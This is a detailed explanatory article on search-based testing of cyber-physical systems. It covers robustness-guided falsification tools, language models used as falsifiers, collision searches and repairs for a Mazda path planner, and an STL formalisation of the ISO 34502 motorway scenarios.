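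FalStar builds an input piece by piece. Each level starts out half as likely to be chosen as the one before it, and becomes less likely as FalStar exhausts it. Within a level, FalStar chooses at random among four options: an untried piece, any piece it has tried, the tried piece with the lowest robustness at that point, and the tried piece that led to the lowest robustness later in the run. It abandons a run if the specification can no longer fail, for instance because a deadline has passed.

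Ernst and colleagues ran 50 searches on each of seven specifications, with at most 300 simulations per search. FalStar succeeded in all 350 searches, Breach with CMA-ES in 296, and random sampling in 214.

The largest difference in speed was on the fuel controller, whose specification requires the air-fuel ratio to settle within one second of a sharp throttle change. FalStar found a violation after 3.9 simulations on average and CMA-ES after 121, and CMA-ES found none in nine of its 50 searches. FalStar was likely faster because its coarsest inputs jump between the extremes and so produce sharp throttle changes immediately.

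Surprisingly, random sampling did better than CMA-ES on the specification that the speed exceeds 40 whenever the car is in fourth gear. It found a violation in 49 of 50 searches and CMA-ES in only six, because robustness doesn't guide the search until the car reaches that gear. For third gear, however, CMA-ES always succeeded and needed fewer simulations than FalStar, 13 against 33. FalStar's advantage depends on counterexamples being common among simple inputs, which was true of these benchmarks but may not be true of a mature product that engineers have already tested at its extremes.

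### Keeping what each simulation reveals

All these methods discard their results when they move on to the next specification, which is wasteful when each simulation takes a long time. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, Waga (2020) pointed out that a simulator of a self-driving car with pedestrians and other traffic runs at roughly real-time speed. Waga, a member of the project, built FalCAuN, a tool that stores its results in a small model of the system.

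FalCAuN first rounds the inputs and outputs to a limited set of values. It then uses the simulation results to build a Mealy machine, a finite diagram of states in which each input leads to an output and a next state. An algorithm can check such a diagram exhaustively. If the diagram contains a path that violates the specification, FalCAuN tries the same input on the simulator. The search ends if the simulator also violates the specification. Otherwise, the diagram contains an error, which FalCAuN corrects.

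If the diagram satisfies the specification, FalCAuN looks for inputs on which the diagram and the simulator disagree. Earlier tools often tried random inputs. Waga instead used robustness to concentrate on inputs that bring the simulator close to a violation, since any violation by the simulator would also be a disagreement with the diagram. If FalCAuN finds no disagreement, it reports that the specification is satisfied, but this result can be wrong.

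The diagram doesn't depend on the specification, so FalCAuN can reuse it for other specifications. This helps engineers who have several possible formulas for one requirement. Waga reported that FalCAuN with a genetic algorithm found violations of more specifications on average than Breach or FalCAuN with random testing, and that it scaled much better than Breach as the number of specifications grew.

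### Reinforcement learning as the search method

Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to generate the input piece by piece during the simulation, based on the system's latest outputs. The usual optimisers fix the whole input before the simulation starts. The network's reward at each step is e^(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the current robustness. It is 0 when ρ is 0, about 1.7 when ρ is −1, and close to −1 when the system is far from a violation.

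The researchers compared two standard learning algorithms, A3C and DDQN, with simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method on nine specifications for the transmission model. Each method had 20 searches per specification and up to 200 simulations per search. On a plain speed limit, DDQN succeeded in every search and A3C in 65 per cent, while simulated annealing and cross-entropy failed every time. But when the specification required the car to stay in first gear for about a second after shifting into it, cross-entropy succeeded in 85 per cent of searches, A3C in 75 per cent and DDQN in 10 per cent. DDQN tended to choose extreme inputs, which don't help with this requirement. The researchers called their results preliminary and tested only one model.

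It is unclear whether this was ERATO work. The preprint has no acknowledgements, and none of its five authors lists an NII affiliation. Akazaki had written a falsification paper with Hasuo in 2015, but that doesn't establish who funded this one.

### The 2025 competition and language models

Researchers' comparisons of their own methods with Breach are hard to combine because each uses different formulas and limits. The annual ARCH-COMP competition gives falsification tools a common set of benchmarks. In 2025, each tool had ten runs per specification and up to 1,500 simulations per run. The organisers count simulations rather than time because participants use different computers.

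FalCAuN and ForeSee both took part in the competition. ForeSee addresses the scale problem by using tree search to choose which parts of a formula to measure numerically and which to treat as simply true or false. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses 21 specifications from the competition, and neither tool led on any of them. FReaK led on 20. It uses simulations to fit a simpler linear model of the system, then computes which input has the lowest robustness in that model.

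In a September 2026 paper, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model as the optimiser. Their prompt contains the specification, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent attempts. For each attempt, it lists the robustness, some output values and the "critical time", the moment that determined the robustness. The language model returns one new input, and the loop continues as usual.

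In one example, the speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle for only the first part of the run reaches 119.6, for a robustness of about 0.4, while full throttle throughout reaches 120.2, for a robustness of about −0.2. The main experiments used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, which found a counterexample on its first attempt in all ten runs. FReaK needed 4.8 simulations on average, and random sampling never found one.

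The method ranked first on 14 of the 21 specifications, including two ties, although it had only 100 simulations per run. On six specifications it succeeded on the first attempt every time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute these results to the meaning of the signal names, and their evidence is good for the speed limit. When they removed the names and the specification from the prompt, the smaller model gpt-5-nano needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed once in ten runs. With both restored, it always succeeded, after 1.4 simulations on average.

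The meaning of the signals doesn't explain every success. On one neural-network benchmark, where FReaK needed 192 simulations, gpt-5-nano succeeded immediately in all ten runs even without any names or specification. Perhaps a simple default guess happens to violate the specification, and FalStar would probably try such a guess early too. Extra information also made some searches worse. On a car-following benchmark, gpt-5-nano went from succeeding in all ten runs to seven when given the full prompt.

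The method suits slow simulators, where saving a simulation is worth the time a query takes. On the transmission benchmark, each round with gpt-5-mini took 82 seconds on average. At that speed, a failed search of 100 rounds would take more than two hours.

### What a search can show

A counterexample is solid evidence that the simulated system violates the formula as written, but it doesn't always reveal a defect. For example, if a car exceeds 120 at full throttle, the gearbox is not at fault, and many benchmark specifications can likewise be violated without a defect. To decide whether there is a defect, an engineer has to check that the input could occur, that the real system behaves like the simulation, and that the formula expresses what people want.

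A failed search shows only that the model satisfied the specification on the inputs tried. Akazaki and colleagues wrote that failure to find a counterexample suggests correctness "to some extent", but that extent can be very small. In the fourth-gear experiment, 44 of 50 searches with CMA-ES found no violation, although random sampling almost always found one. The language model found no violation in 40 runs across four specifications for which FReaK found one every time. Two of these specifications concern gear changes, where robustness stays at fixed levels and so gives the search little direction.

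A search that finds no failures is better evidence if the same method, with the same budget, finds faults that engineers have deliberately inserted into the system. With random sampling, if 300 independent inputs all pass, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 100 inputs drawn in the same way would fail. Such a test can easily miss rare failures. On the transmission specification that was hardest for random sampling, Ernst and colleagues' figures imply about one violation in 7,300 simulations. An optimiser's inputs depend on one another, so the 95 per cent bound doesn't apply to them.

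FalCAuN provides more information after a failure, because an engineer can inspect its diagram for behaviour that the search never reached. In principle, black-box checking can prove that a specification holds if the tests are thorough enough and an upper limit on the number of states in the system is known. A car whose speed varies continuously has infinitely many states, so such a proof would cover only a version of the car with rounded values.

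## Searching a carmaker's path planner for avoidable collisions

Published benchmarks are good for comparing search algorithms, but they can't show whether a search finds anything useful in a carmaker's own software. Ishikawa's group in the ERATO project studied this question using a path planner that Mazda supplied as a research prototype.

### How the planner chooses a path

Like the Mazda prototype in the pull-over simulations, this planner chooses among short candidate paths by a weighted score. The score is a sum of penalties for such things as coming close to another car or braking hard, and the planner picks the path with the lowest total. According to *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (2019), the planner came with weights already calibrated to satisfactory values.

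The weights determine which compromise the planner makes. In the following invented example, the subject vehicle is approaching a slower car and there are only two penalties.

| Path | Closeness penalty | Jolting penalty | Cost with weights 4 and 5 | Cost with weights 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Brake gently | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Brake hard | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

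The planner brakes gently when the weights are 4 for closeness and 5 for jolting, and hard when they are swapped. A planner designed this way doesn't rule out dangerous paths. It only gives them a higher penalty, so it can still choose one if the alternatives have even higher penalties.

### Collisions that the planner could not prevent

The group used evolutionary search to find dangerous situations. This method works like robustness-guided falsification but is guided by a danger score. The program varies the positions and movements of other road users, keeps the most dangerous scenarios, combines and alters them, and repeats the process.

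A search that rewards only danger tends to find collisions that no driver could have avoided. If the subject vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s when a van pulls out of a parking space eight metres ahead, even braking at 8 m/s² takes 12.25 metres, so without room to swerve the vehicles collide. This scenario scores very high but leaves the engineer nothing to fix. Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether a test outcome is a fault.

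In its 2020 announcement of the group's method, JST considered it impossible to write out all the criteria for which scenarios are realistic and when the subject vehicle is not to blame. Strict limits on the scenarios would also remove realistic cases, such as another driver being slightly rough.

### Judging a collision by changing the weights

*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) defines a collision as avoidable if the same planner with different weights gets through the same scenario without it. This definition needs no expert knowledge of traffic. Ishikawa explained that nobody can list everything that makes an accident the car's own fault, so the group looks for accidents that could easily have been avoided.

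The group compared two ways of searching. The sequential search follows industrial practice. It first evolves a scenario until it ends in a collision, then looks for planner weights under which that scenario ends safely. The combined search evolves a scenario and a set of alternative weights together. *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, a project poster by Calò, Liu and colleagues, lists two objectives for the combined search, which are to maximise the difference in danger between the original planner and the reweighted one, and to keep the new weights as close as possible to the original ones.

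Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the van scenario has a danger of 0.9 under both sets of weights, while a scenario with a car merging from the side has a danger of 0.7 with the original weights and 0.1 with the new ones. The first step of the sequential approach selects the van scenario, and the second step then fails because no weights help. The combined approach selects the merging car scenario because the new weights reduce its danger by 0.6. In the experiments, the combined approach found more avoidable collisions, and it found some even when the sequential approach found none. Calò and colleagues explain that the sequential approach's first search can select collisions too severe for any weights to prevent.

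The group also worked with the Technical University of Munich on searches within particular situations, such as overtaking or passing a parked car. These searches found collisions that clearly needed attention in each of several situations. An engineer therefore only has to describe a situation roughly.

The definition has two weaknesses. First, different weights can only choose among the paths that the planner lists, so the method can overlook serious faults in how the planner generates paths. If the list never includes a swerve onto an empty shoulder, for example, the search will treat a collision as unavoidable even though a better planner would have avoided it. Second, alternative weights can avoid a collision by luck, for instance by making the subject vehicle drive a little slower and reach the junction after the other car has left. The requirement for small changes limits this second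 problem but doesn't remove it. Without that requirement, almost any collision would count as avoidable, because weights that kept the subject vehicle nearly stationary would prevent it.

The subject vehicle is also not necessarily responsible for an avoidable collision. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in recklessly is responsible for the collision, even if the subject vehicle could have prevented it by braking harder. Avoidability is more useful than responsibility for debugging, because engineers want to know everything the car could have done. A court or an insurer would need to know who was responsible.

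*Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) instead defines avoidability without reference to any particular planner, by formally separating conditions in which a collision can be avoided from those in which it can't. Tran and colleagues write that existing studies often generate collisions without a principled way to tell whether they were avoidable. A formal criterion can be the same for every manufacturer, whereas the weight-changing test depends on how good Mazda's planner already is. But someone has to state the criterion for each type of situation, which is the work that Ishikawa's group wanted to avoid.

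### Searching for chosen manoeuvres

A planner that never crashed in testing may still have behaved in only a few ways. For example, the subject vehicle might pass through most simulated right turns without braking, and engineers would never see how it handles a long wait or an abrupt stop. Arcaini, Zhang and Ishikawa presented a search for such missing cases in *Targeting Patterns of Driving Characteristics in Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* at ICST, a software testing conference, in April 2021.

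The researchers describe a path by its driving characteristics, such as forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and curvature. The engineer chooses one characteristic, or a pair that should occur together or at different times. An evolutionary search then looks for a scenario in which the planner's path shows the chosen pattern for as long as possible. Duration matters because a brief peak in acceleration may be incidental, while three seconds of it reflect a decision by the planner. The search also avoids producing only dangerous situations, so engineers can examine hard braking or sharp steering outside emergencies.

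In a right turn at an intersection, the search produced strong acceleration together with sharp steering, and strong acceleration after strong braking. National Institute of Informatics' *Automated Technique to Discover Automatically Simulation Configurations for Behaviors Hard to Test* (2021) reports that these patterns occurred only when other cars entered the intersection at very specific moments and that random simulation rarely caused them. The announcement gives no figure for how rarely, so it supports the claim that the search reaches unusual behaviour but does not show how many simulations it saves.

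The group also measured whether tests were sufficient using weight coverage, which changes one of the planner's weights and checks whether any test scenario now leads to a different path. If none does, the tests never put the planner in a situation where that weight mattered. Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues (2021) present both measures together, as coverage of the planner's types of decision and of its types of manoeuvre. Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues (2023) continued the work on the planner's parameters in *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty*.

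### Searching for combinations of failures

The study of November 2021 returned to failures and asked which of them occur together. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeting Requirements Violations of Autonomous Driving Systems by Dynamic Evolutionary Search*, checked the planner against seven requirements in four categories:

| Category, most important first | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Stability | No impossible steering angles |
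| Safety | A safe distance from other objects |
| Compliance | Obey the speed limit; stop at red lights; stay in the correct lane |
| Comfort | No large changes in speed; no large changes in acceleration |

Each of the seven requirements is either met or violated, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, including the one with no violations. The combinations help with debugging because similar crashes can have different causes. In one simulated right turn, the subject vehicle brakes hard for a crossing car and still hits it. In another, it accelerates past the speed limit to get in front of the crossing car and still hits it. Only the second crash suggests a problem with how the planner handles the speed limit.

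The method, called EMOOD, starts with the most severe combination, in which the subject vehicle commits every type of violation, and runs an evolutionary search for a scenario that produces it. After each round, EMOOD chooses the next target using two equally weighted rankings. One ranks combinations by severity, with the order of the categories taken from Mazda's planner. The other ranks them by estimated likelihood. When the search finds a combination, those with fewer of the same violations move up this second ranking, and when it fails to find one, they move down. This saves effort on impossible targets. National Institute of Informatics (2021) gives the example of excessive sideways acceleration, which is unlikely in an overtaking scenario.

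Luo and colleagues tested two situations with left-hand traffic. In the first, the subject vehicle overtakes a slow car while another approaches from behind, and in the second it turns right at an intersection with three other vehicles. The search could vary 15 quantities in the first and 12 in the second, such as starting positions, speeds and the timing of the traffic light. Each run could simulate up to 20,000 scenarios, and the researchers repeated every method ten times. The table gives the average number of combinations found per run.

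| Method | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 11.8 | 21.2 |
| Evolutionary search, always aiming at the most severe combination | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Evolutionary search, taking targets in order of severity | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| EMOOD | 30.7 | 28.8 |

EMOOD's lead over random scenarios was much larger for overtaking, which has more quantities to vary. For overtaking, it found an average of 1.9 of the 32 most severe combinations per run, against 0.1 for random scenarios. Over all ten runs, it found 42 of the 43 combinations that any method found. A run took about 15 hours with 30 simulations in parallel. Random testing took two hours longer because the simulator stops at a collision and random scenarios caused fewer collisions.

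The comparison is fair in that every method had the same number of simulations, and the differences between EMOOD and the other three methods are statistically significant in both situations. But two of those three are reduced versions of EMOOD, so the experiment mainly shows that each part of the method contributes. It covers one planner and two situations.

The number of combinations is also a poor guide to the number of faults. The requirements have hard thresholds, so exceeding the speed limit by one per cent counts the same as exceeding it by fifty. This study did not apply the avoidability test either. Each scenario began with safe distances between the vehicles, but the other vehicles then followed fixed equations, whatever the subject vehicle did. Some of the crashes may therefore have been unavoidable.

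### Repairing the planner

JST cautioned in 2020 that each set of weights that avoided a collision worked only for that accident. The search had found the weights to judge whether that accident was avoidable, and using them as a general fix might make the planner worse in other situations.

The group therefore next searched for repairs that work more widely. Each candidate now combines several scenarios with a single set of alternative weights. The search increases the reduction in danger across all these scenarios, again while changing the weights as little as possible. The resulting repair is less likely to fit just one accident, but it could still fail in scenarios outside the search. An engineer would have to test the weights on new scenarios and check that the ride has not become too jerky or slow.

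Calò and colleagues also concluded that no single set of weights is best everywhere. They rebuilt the planner so that it changes its weights during the drive in response to its surroundings. The drawback is that each set of weights and each switch between sets also needs testing.

In the November study, Luo and colleagues changed the planner to prevent one of the collisions. In the most severe of the right-turn scenarios that only EMOOD found, the subject vehicle accelerated to 16.82 m/s, slightly above the limit of 16.67 m/s (60 km/h). At the intersection it met a car crossing from the left, braked and steered too sharply, and collided with a car from the right. The researchers suspected that the planner was not sensitive enough to speeding. When they added a penalty for paths that break the speed limit and reran the scenario, the subject vehicle peaked at 15.9 m/s, let the second car pass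 and met all seven requirements.

This is one successful rerun of one scenario, and the explanation is doubtful. An excess of 0.15 m/s adds less than a metre over five seconds, which is unlikely to cause a crash. The new penalty probably slowed the car throughout and changed when it reached the intersection. If so, the modified planner might collide with another car that arrives a little later.

Engineers have to understand a failure before they can repair the planner, but an evolved scenario often contains vehicles that have nothing to do with the failure. Arcaini, Ishikawa and Zhang (2022) describe a search that reduces a scenario to the smallest version that still shows the same failure.

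### What is public about Mazda's use of the searches

Mazda provided the planner, discussed testing principles with the researchers and suggested how to rank the combinations of failures. Luo and colleagues say their findings are useful to the company's engineers. Ishikawa said that the group's simple idea had produced very useful results on material from industry. In 2021 he described many studies on Mazda's prototype. All these statements come from the researchers.

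It is unclear from the announcements whether Mazda has run the searches on production software or changed the prototype because of them. Mazda engineers co-wrote the paper on the pull-over rule, but none of the three papers on avoidable collisions, driving patterns and combined failures has an author from Mazda. The group presented two of the papers in a conference track for industrial applications, which reflects where the problem came from but is not evidence of adoption. The public record shows at most that Mazda found the collaboration worth several years of access to a research prototype.

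The institute described the techniques as generic and hoped to adapt them to other carmakers' demands. There is some evidence that the group's search methods work outside Mazda's planner. Its tool Frenetic generates virtual roads that make a lane-keeping system drift as far as possible from the centre of its lane. Arcaini and colleagues reported that Frenetic had one of the best failure-detection rates in a 2021 competition and produced the most diverse set of tests.

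### Newer tests of planners

The Mazda searches mostly treat the planner as a black box with adjustable weights. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) also use the source code. They tested Baidu Apollo, an open-source Level 4 driving system whose planner first classifies the situation as one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping in an emergency. From the code, they extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes and combined the ones they could test with 32 behaviours of other vehicles. They then varied those behaviours to search for cases where the car collided, stopped moving or didn't complete its trip.

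Of 20,635 tests, 520 (about 2.5 per cent) showed hazardous behaviour. Kim and colleagues sorted these by hand into 15 root causes and patched four, which removed those problems without apparent side effects. A patch that removes a hazard is evidence that the planner could have avoided it, as a successful change of weights is for Mazda's planner. Patches can also fix faults in the program's logic that no change of weights would fix. SafePlanner's second and third kinds of failure also matter for repair, because the easiest way to avoid collisions is to drive so timidly that the car never arrives.

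The approach depends on access to the code and on a lot of manual analysis, and the tests covered only 63 per cent of the planner's decision outcomes. But Apollo is public, so other researchers can check the faults, which they can't do with Mazda's prototype.

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), which has co-authors at the Japanese driving-software company TIER IV, criticises searches that concentrate on scenarios close to a collision. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) looks for scenarios in which two versions of a driving system behave differently, to catch updates that make it worse. A developer who had just repaired a planner by changing its weights could use such a search to find what the repair broke.

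Language models can also propose the changes. *DrPlanner* (2024) uses one to diagnose and repair motion planners, including their cost functions. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the model receives the current weights, a description of the scenario and optionally a user's request. It returns new whole-number weights from 0 to 10 with a plain-language explanation. The explanation may help an engineer review the change, but the new weights need to be tested on other scenarios, just as weights from an evolutionary search do.

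### From a cost function to a learned planner

The searches for driving patterns and combined failures should extend to a learned planner with little change, because they need only a simulator, a scenario to vary and the path the car drives. They would take more work if the planner works directly from camera images, since the simulator would have to produce realistic pictures, and a failure could come from the pictures instead of the traffic.

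The avoidability test is harder to transfer to neural networks. It works for Mazda's planner because the planner has few weights and each has a meaning, so a small change shifts priorities modestly, such as by trading a little comfort for more distance. A neural network may have millions of weights without individual meanings. Some small change to them could probably prevent almost any given collision while ruining the network's driving in other situations, and the test would then label nearly every collision avoidable. A developer could instead compare the network with an earlier version of itself, a conventional planner or a formal criterion like that of Tran and colleagues.

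Repair also differs when a neural network replaces the cost function. An engineer can quickly add a penalty for speeding to a cost function and predict the direction of its effect. With a network, the developer would retrain it on the failing scenarios, which can alter behaviour that was previously sound. Many designs combine the two. If a network only proposes the candidate paths and a weighted sum still chooses among them, the group's method applies to that choice, but it cannot repair a network that never proposes a safe path.

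## Writing a safety standard's dangerous scenarios in logic

An engineer searching Mazda's planner for failures needs only a rough description of the situation, such as a right turn with three other cars, but different manufacturers need an exact one to run the same test. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 34502, a framework for testing automated vehicles against a list of dangerous scenarios. For each scenario, a developer assesses whether the vehicle avoids a collision or, if that is impossible, limits the harm.

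In April 2024 the National Institute of Informatics announced that a team including Hasuo and Masaki Waga of Kyoto University had translated part of the list from English into STL. Mitsubishi Electric had proposed the standard as a case study, and two of the company's engineers co-wrote the paper.

### The carmakers' framework

ISO 34502 grew out of a framework that the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association first released in October 2020. The fourth version, *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework*, dates from March 2026. Like Mobileye in its 2017 paper, the association considers mileage too slow a way to demonstrate safety, and it cites an estimate that 95 per cent confidence would take about 11 billion miles.

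The framework starts from a United Nations principle that automated vehicles must not cause injury or death in accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This gives four cases:

| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | The vehicle must avoid the accident | The vehicle should limit the harm |
| Not foreseeable | Developers should learn from the event | Society deals with it, for example through insurance |

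The evaluation covers only accidents that are both foreseeable and preventable, and it begins only once a danger affects the driving. For example, a lorry ahead whose load looks likely to fall is outside its scope, because the association treats such anticipation as an area where manufacturers compete.

To set the two boundaries, the framework takes the foreseeable range of speeds and distances from real traffic and uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to determine what is preventable. *ADS Safety Assurance Initiative in Japan* (2025), from DIVP, a project that builds simulations for testing automated driving, lists both tasks among the achievements of SAKURA, a Japanese research project that measures traffic.

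The third version extended the traffic scenarios from motorways to general roads, and the fourth added pedestrians and a scheme for cyclists. The STL formulas cover only motorways.

### Twenty-four scenarios in words

ISO 34502 sorts risks by the three stages of an automated driving system. Light reflections can disturb perception, strong wind can disturb control, and the road layout or other drivers can disturb planning. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Mansion and colleagues, 2024) formalises the planning risks, called traffic disturbances, for ordinary vehicles on motorways.

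The standard defines 24 scenarios by combining three factors. The road section is a main roadway, a merge zone or a departure zone. The subject vehicle either keeps its lane or changes lanes. The other vehicle cuts in, cuts out, accelerates behind the subject vehicle or decelerates in front of it.

Engineers can disagree about what such descriptions mean. The institute's example is a "forcible lane change", which can be interpreted in several ways. Software can't process the descriptions either, so a developer would have to write a new program for each scenario to find it in recorded drives or produce it in a simulator.

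### Building a formula from modules

All 24 formulas join the same parts with "and": a safe start, the road section, the starting positions, the subject vehicle's behaviour and the other vehicle's behaviour. The researchers had to write the last three parts only for the eight main-roadway scenarios, because the other sixteen reuse them with a different road section.

The formulas also share one definition of danger. Two vehicles are too close if they violate the RSS safe distance both lengthwise and sideways, and there is danger if they stay too close for a chosen time *m*, which may be zero. The formulas use RSS only as a measure and don't assign responsibility to either driver.

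For the lengthwise distance, the team assumed a response time of 0.6 seconds, with a_max = 5 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². They chose b_min so that the result roughly matches "halber Tacho", a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. At 100 km/h, the formula gives about 48 metres and the rule gives 50. These values are more lenient than those in the earlier worked example, requiring 42 metres instead of 58 at 25 m/s.

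In scenario 1, another vehicle cuts in while the subject vehicle keeps to its lane, L, on the main roadway. With the team's names simplified, the formula is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\Box_{\le 0.6}\,\neg\,\text{tooClose}\;\wedge\;\text{mainRoad}\\
&\wedge\;(\text{subjectInL}\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;\text{danger})\\
&\wedge\;\neg\,\text{bothInL}\\
&\wedge\;\Diamond\bigl(\text{danger}\wedge\Diamond_{\le m}(\text{bothInL}\wedge\text{otherAhead})\bigr)
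\end{aligned}$$

where 𝒰 is the "until" operator.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| □≤0.6 ¬tooClose | The vehicles are not too close at any time in the first 0.6 seconds |
| mainRoad | Both vehicles are on the main roadway |
| subjectInL 𝒰 danger | Danger arises at some moment, and the subject vehicle is in L until then |
| ¬bothInL | The other vehicle is outside L at the start |
| ◇(danger ∧ …) | At some moment there is danger, and at most *m* seconds later both vehicles are in L with the other one ahead |

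Suppose both cars travel at 100 km/h in neighbouring lanes, with the other car 20 metres ahead and 1.95 metres to the side. The lengthwise gap is far below 48 metres, but there is no danger yet, because RSS, with the team's sideways limits of 1.5 m/s², requires only 1.08 metres to the side as long as neither car drifts. After two seconds the other car starts to move towards L at 1 m/s. The required sideways distance jumps to 2.6 metres, so the danger begins while the car is still in its own lane. About a second later it crosses the line, which satisfies the last clause. If the car had been 60 metres ahead, the same movement would count as an ordinary lane change under the formula.

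In scenario 2, the car ahead leaves the lane and uncovers a slower vehicle, much like the last-moment swerve in which RSS doesn't settle who is responsible. This scenario needed a special formula because the ordinary cut-out module requires danger between the subject vehicle and the departing car, whereas here the danger comes from the uncovered vehicle.

### Checking the formulas on recorded traffic

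Reimann and colleagues tested their formulas on highD, a public set of vehicle tracks recorded by drones above German motorways. They found 99,656 pairs of cars that were too close at some point. In many cases the cars were already too close when they came into view, so the recording doesn't show how the danger arose. The team kept the 32,398 cases in which the cars were safe for at least 0.6 seconds before the danger, and checked how many matched at least one formula.

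They tried three readings of the standard:

| Reading | Cases matched | Share | Cut-ins (scenario 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 24,038 | 74.2% | 4,091 |
| Also counts a vehicle that is speeding up or braking, whatever its relative speed | 30,288 | 93.5% | 4,091 |
| Also counts vehicles partly alongside, and cut-ins behind the subject vehicle | 31,139 | 96.1% | 9,364 |

When the team required the danger to last 0.6 seconds instead of an instant, each share rose by less than one percentage point. They concluded that their extended version is suitable for detecting critical scenarios.

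The 96 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had labelled the recordings independently. The team's own definition of danger determined which cases counted, and every scenario formula contains that definition, so a false alarm was impossible. The test therefore shows that the scenarios describe nearly all the cases in which two cars in these recordings came too close by the RSS measure, but not that a traffic expert would call those cases dangerous. The team found almost 100,000 pairs, which suggests that the measure mostly picks up everyday tailgating.

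The team tested seven of the 24 formulas. Their program could handle only two vehicles, which excluded scenario 2, and the highD dataset has no merge or departure zones, so it could not be used for scenarios that need them. The team also left out lorries, whose different physical characteristics should lead to different scenarios. The Japanese carmakers' framework complements this test by checking its own scenarios against accident records from Germany, the United States and Japan.

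### Choices that the standard left open

The literal reading did worst on "acceleration" and "deceleration". ISO 34502 explains that these words refer to differences in speed relative to the subject vehicle, so the team first counted a vehicle ahead as decelerating only if it was slower than the subject vehicle. This misses some dangerous braking. Suppose the subject vehicle drives at 25 m/s, 40 metres behind a car at 27 m/s, and the car in front starts to brake at 2 m/s². The safe distance is 35.7 metres at first, but it grows as the front car slows. After about 0.8 seconds the safe distance reaches 41 metres and exceeds the gap, but the front car is still faster than the subject vehicle, so it does not count as decelerating under the literal reading.

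The word "ahead" was the other problem. The literal version requires one vehicle to be completely in front of the other, while the last version in the table compares only their front ends. That version also drops the requirement for cut-ins, so a car can cut in behind the subject vehicle. This change more than doubled the number of cut-ins in scenario 1.

Earlier studies of the same recordings differ even more widely:

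| Definition | Measure of danger | Cut-ins | Decelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, 2020 | Time to collision below 4 s | 144 | 22 |
| Schneider and colleagues, 2020 | Time gap below 2 s | 7,219 | 112 |
| Zlocki and colleagues, 2022 | None | 1,017 | 26,846 |
| Reimann and colleagues, extended version | RSS distance | 9,364 | 26,008 |

The counts of cut-ins differ by a factor of 65, although each may follow correctly from its definition. Reimann and colleagues argue that their count isn't too high because each part of their definition is natural, and they note that it is close to the 7,219 found with a two-second gap. But the two earlier studies count only cars that enter in front of the subject vehicle, so the literal version's 4,091 is a fairer comparison. The deceleration counts depend mostly on the braking condition. Schneider and colleagues required hard braking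 above a threshold they had to choose, while the RSS formulas don't need one.

The formulas also do not separate types of events well. A car that cuts in slightly slower than the subject vehicle can match both the cut-in and deceleration scenarios. Under the literal reading, the team found 21,941 cases with a faster car behind and exactly as many with a slower car ahead, presumably the same events seen from each of the two cars. Adding up the scenarios to estimate how often danger arises would count such events twice. The researchers point out that the standard is meant to cover every disturbance, not to classify them, and they left refined descriptions to future work.

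### What the formulas make possible

Monitoring is the simplest use, because existing software can search a company's driving logs for events that match an STL formula. The team's prototype took about two hours on a laptop to check all seven formulas on the 32,398 cases. An engineer can see how a new version of the planner handled the cut-ins in last month's drives without writing a cut-in detector. Organisations such as SAKURA could also use the speeds and distances in the matches to estimate what is foreseeable, as long as everyone uses the same formula.

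Engineers can also use the same formulas to generate tests. They give the negation of a scenario formula to a falsification tool such as Breach, and any input that violates the negation produces the scenario. One tool can therefore generate tests for many scenarios.

This search would probably run into the scale problem described earlier. Lengthwise margins are often tens of metres and sideways margins are only one or two, so one can mask the other. The team found that a modified version of the "too close" formula works better when a tool needs a numerical robustness value instead of "true" or "false".

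Neither use determines whether a car passes. The formula for scenario 1 is true when another vehicle cuts in dangerously, whatever the subject vehicle does afterwards. It also matches unavoidable cut-ins, which the evaluation excludes. A tester therefore needs a second criterion, such as the carmakers' model of a careful driver or a formal test of avoidability.

### Precise formulas that express the wrong requirement

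Once the team has written a scenario in STL, two programs will always give the same answer about whether a recording matches it, even if the formula is wrong. The team's early formulas lacked the clause requiring a safe start, and many of them were true for recordings in which the vehicles were too close from the beginning. This happened because "A until B" holds immediately if B is already true. The notation doesn't show that the clause is missing.

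To find such mistakes, the researchers used STL Debugger, a browser tool they had developed with colleagues. It can evaluate a formula on a given signal or generate a signal that satisfies the formula. Given an early, looser definition of danger, it generated a signal in which two vehicles were too far apart to affect each other, which led the team to adopt the RSS distance. After a formula is edited, the tool can generate a signal that satisfies the old version but not the new one. The method works only if the person looking at the signal notices that something is wrong, and it checks the formula against that person's intention, not that of the committee behind the standard.

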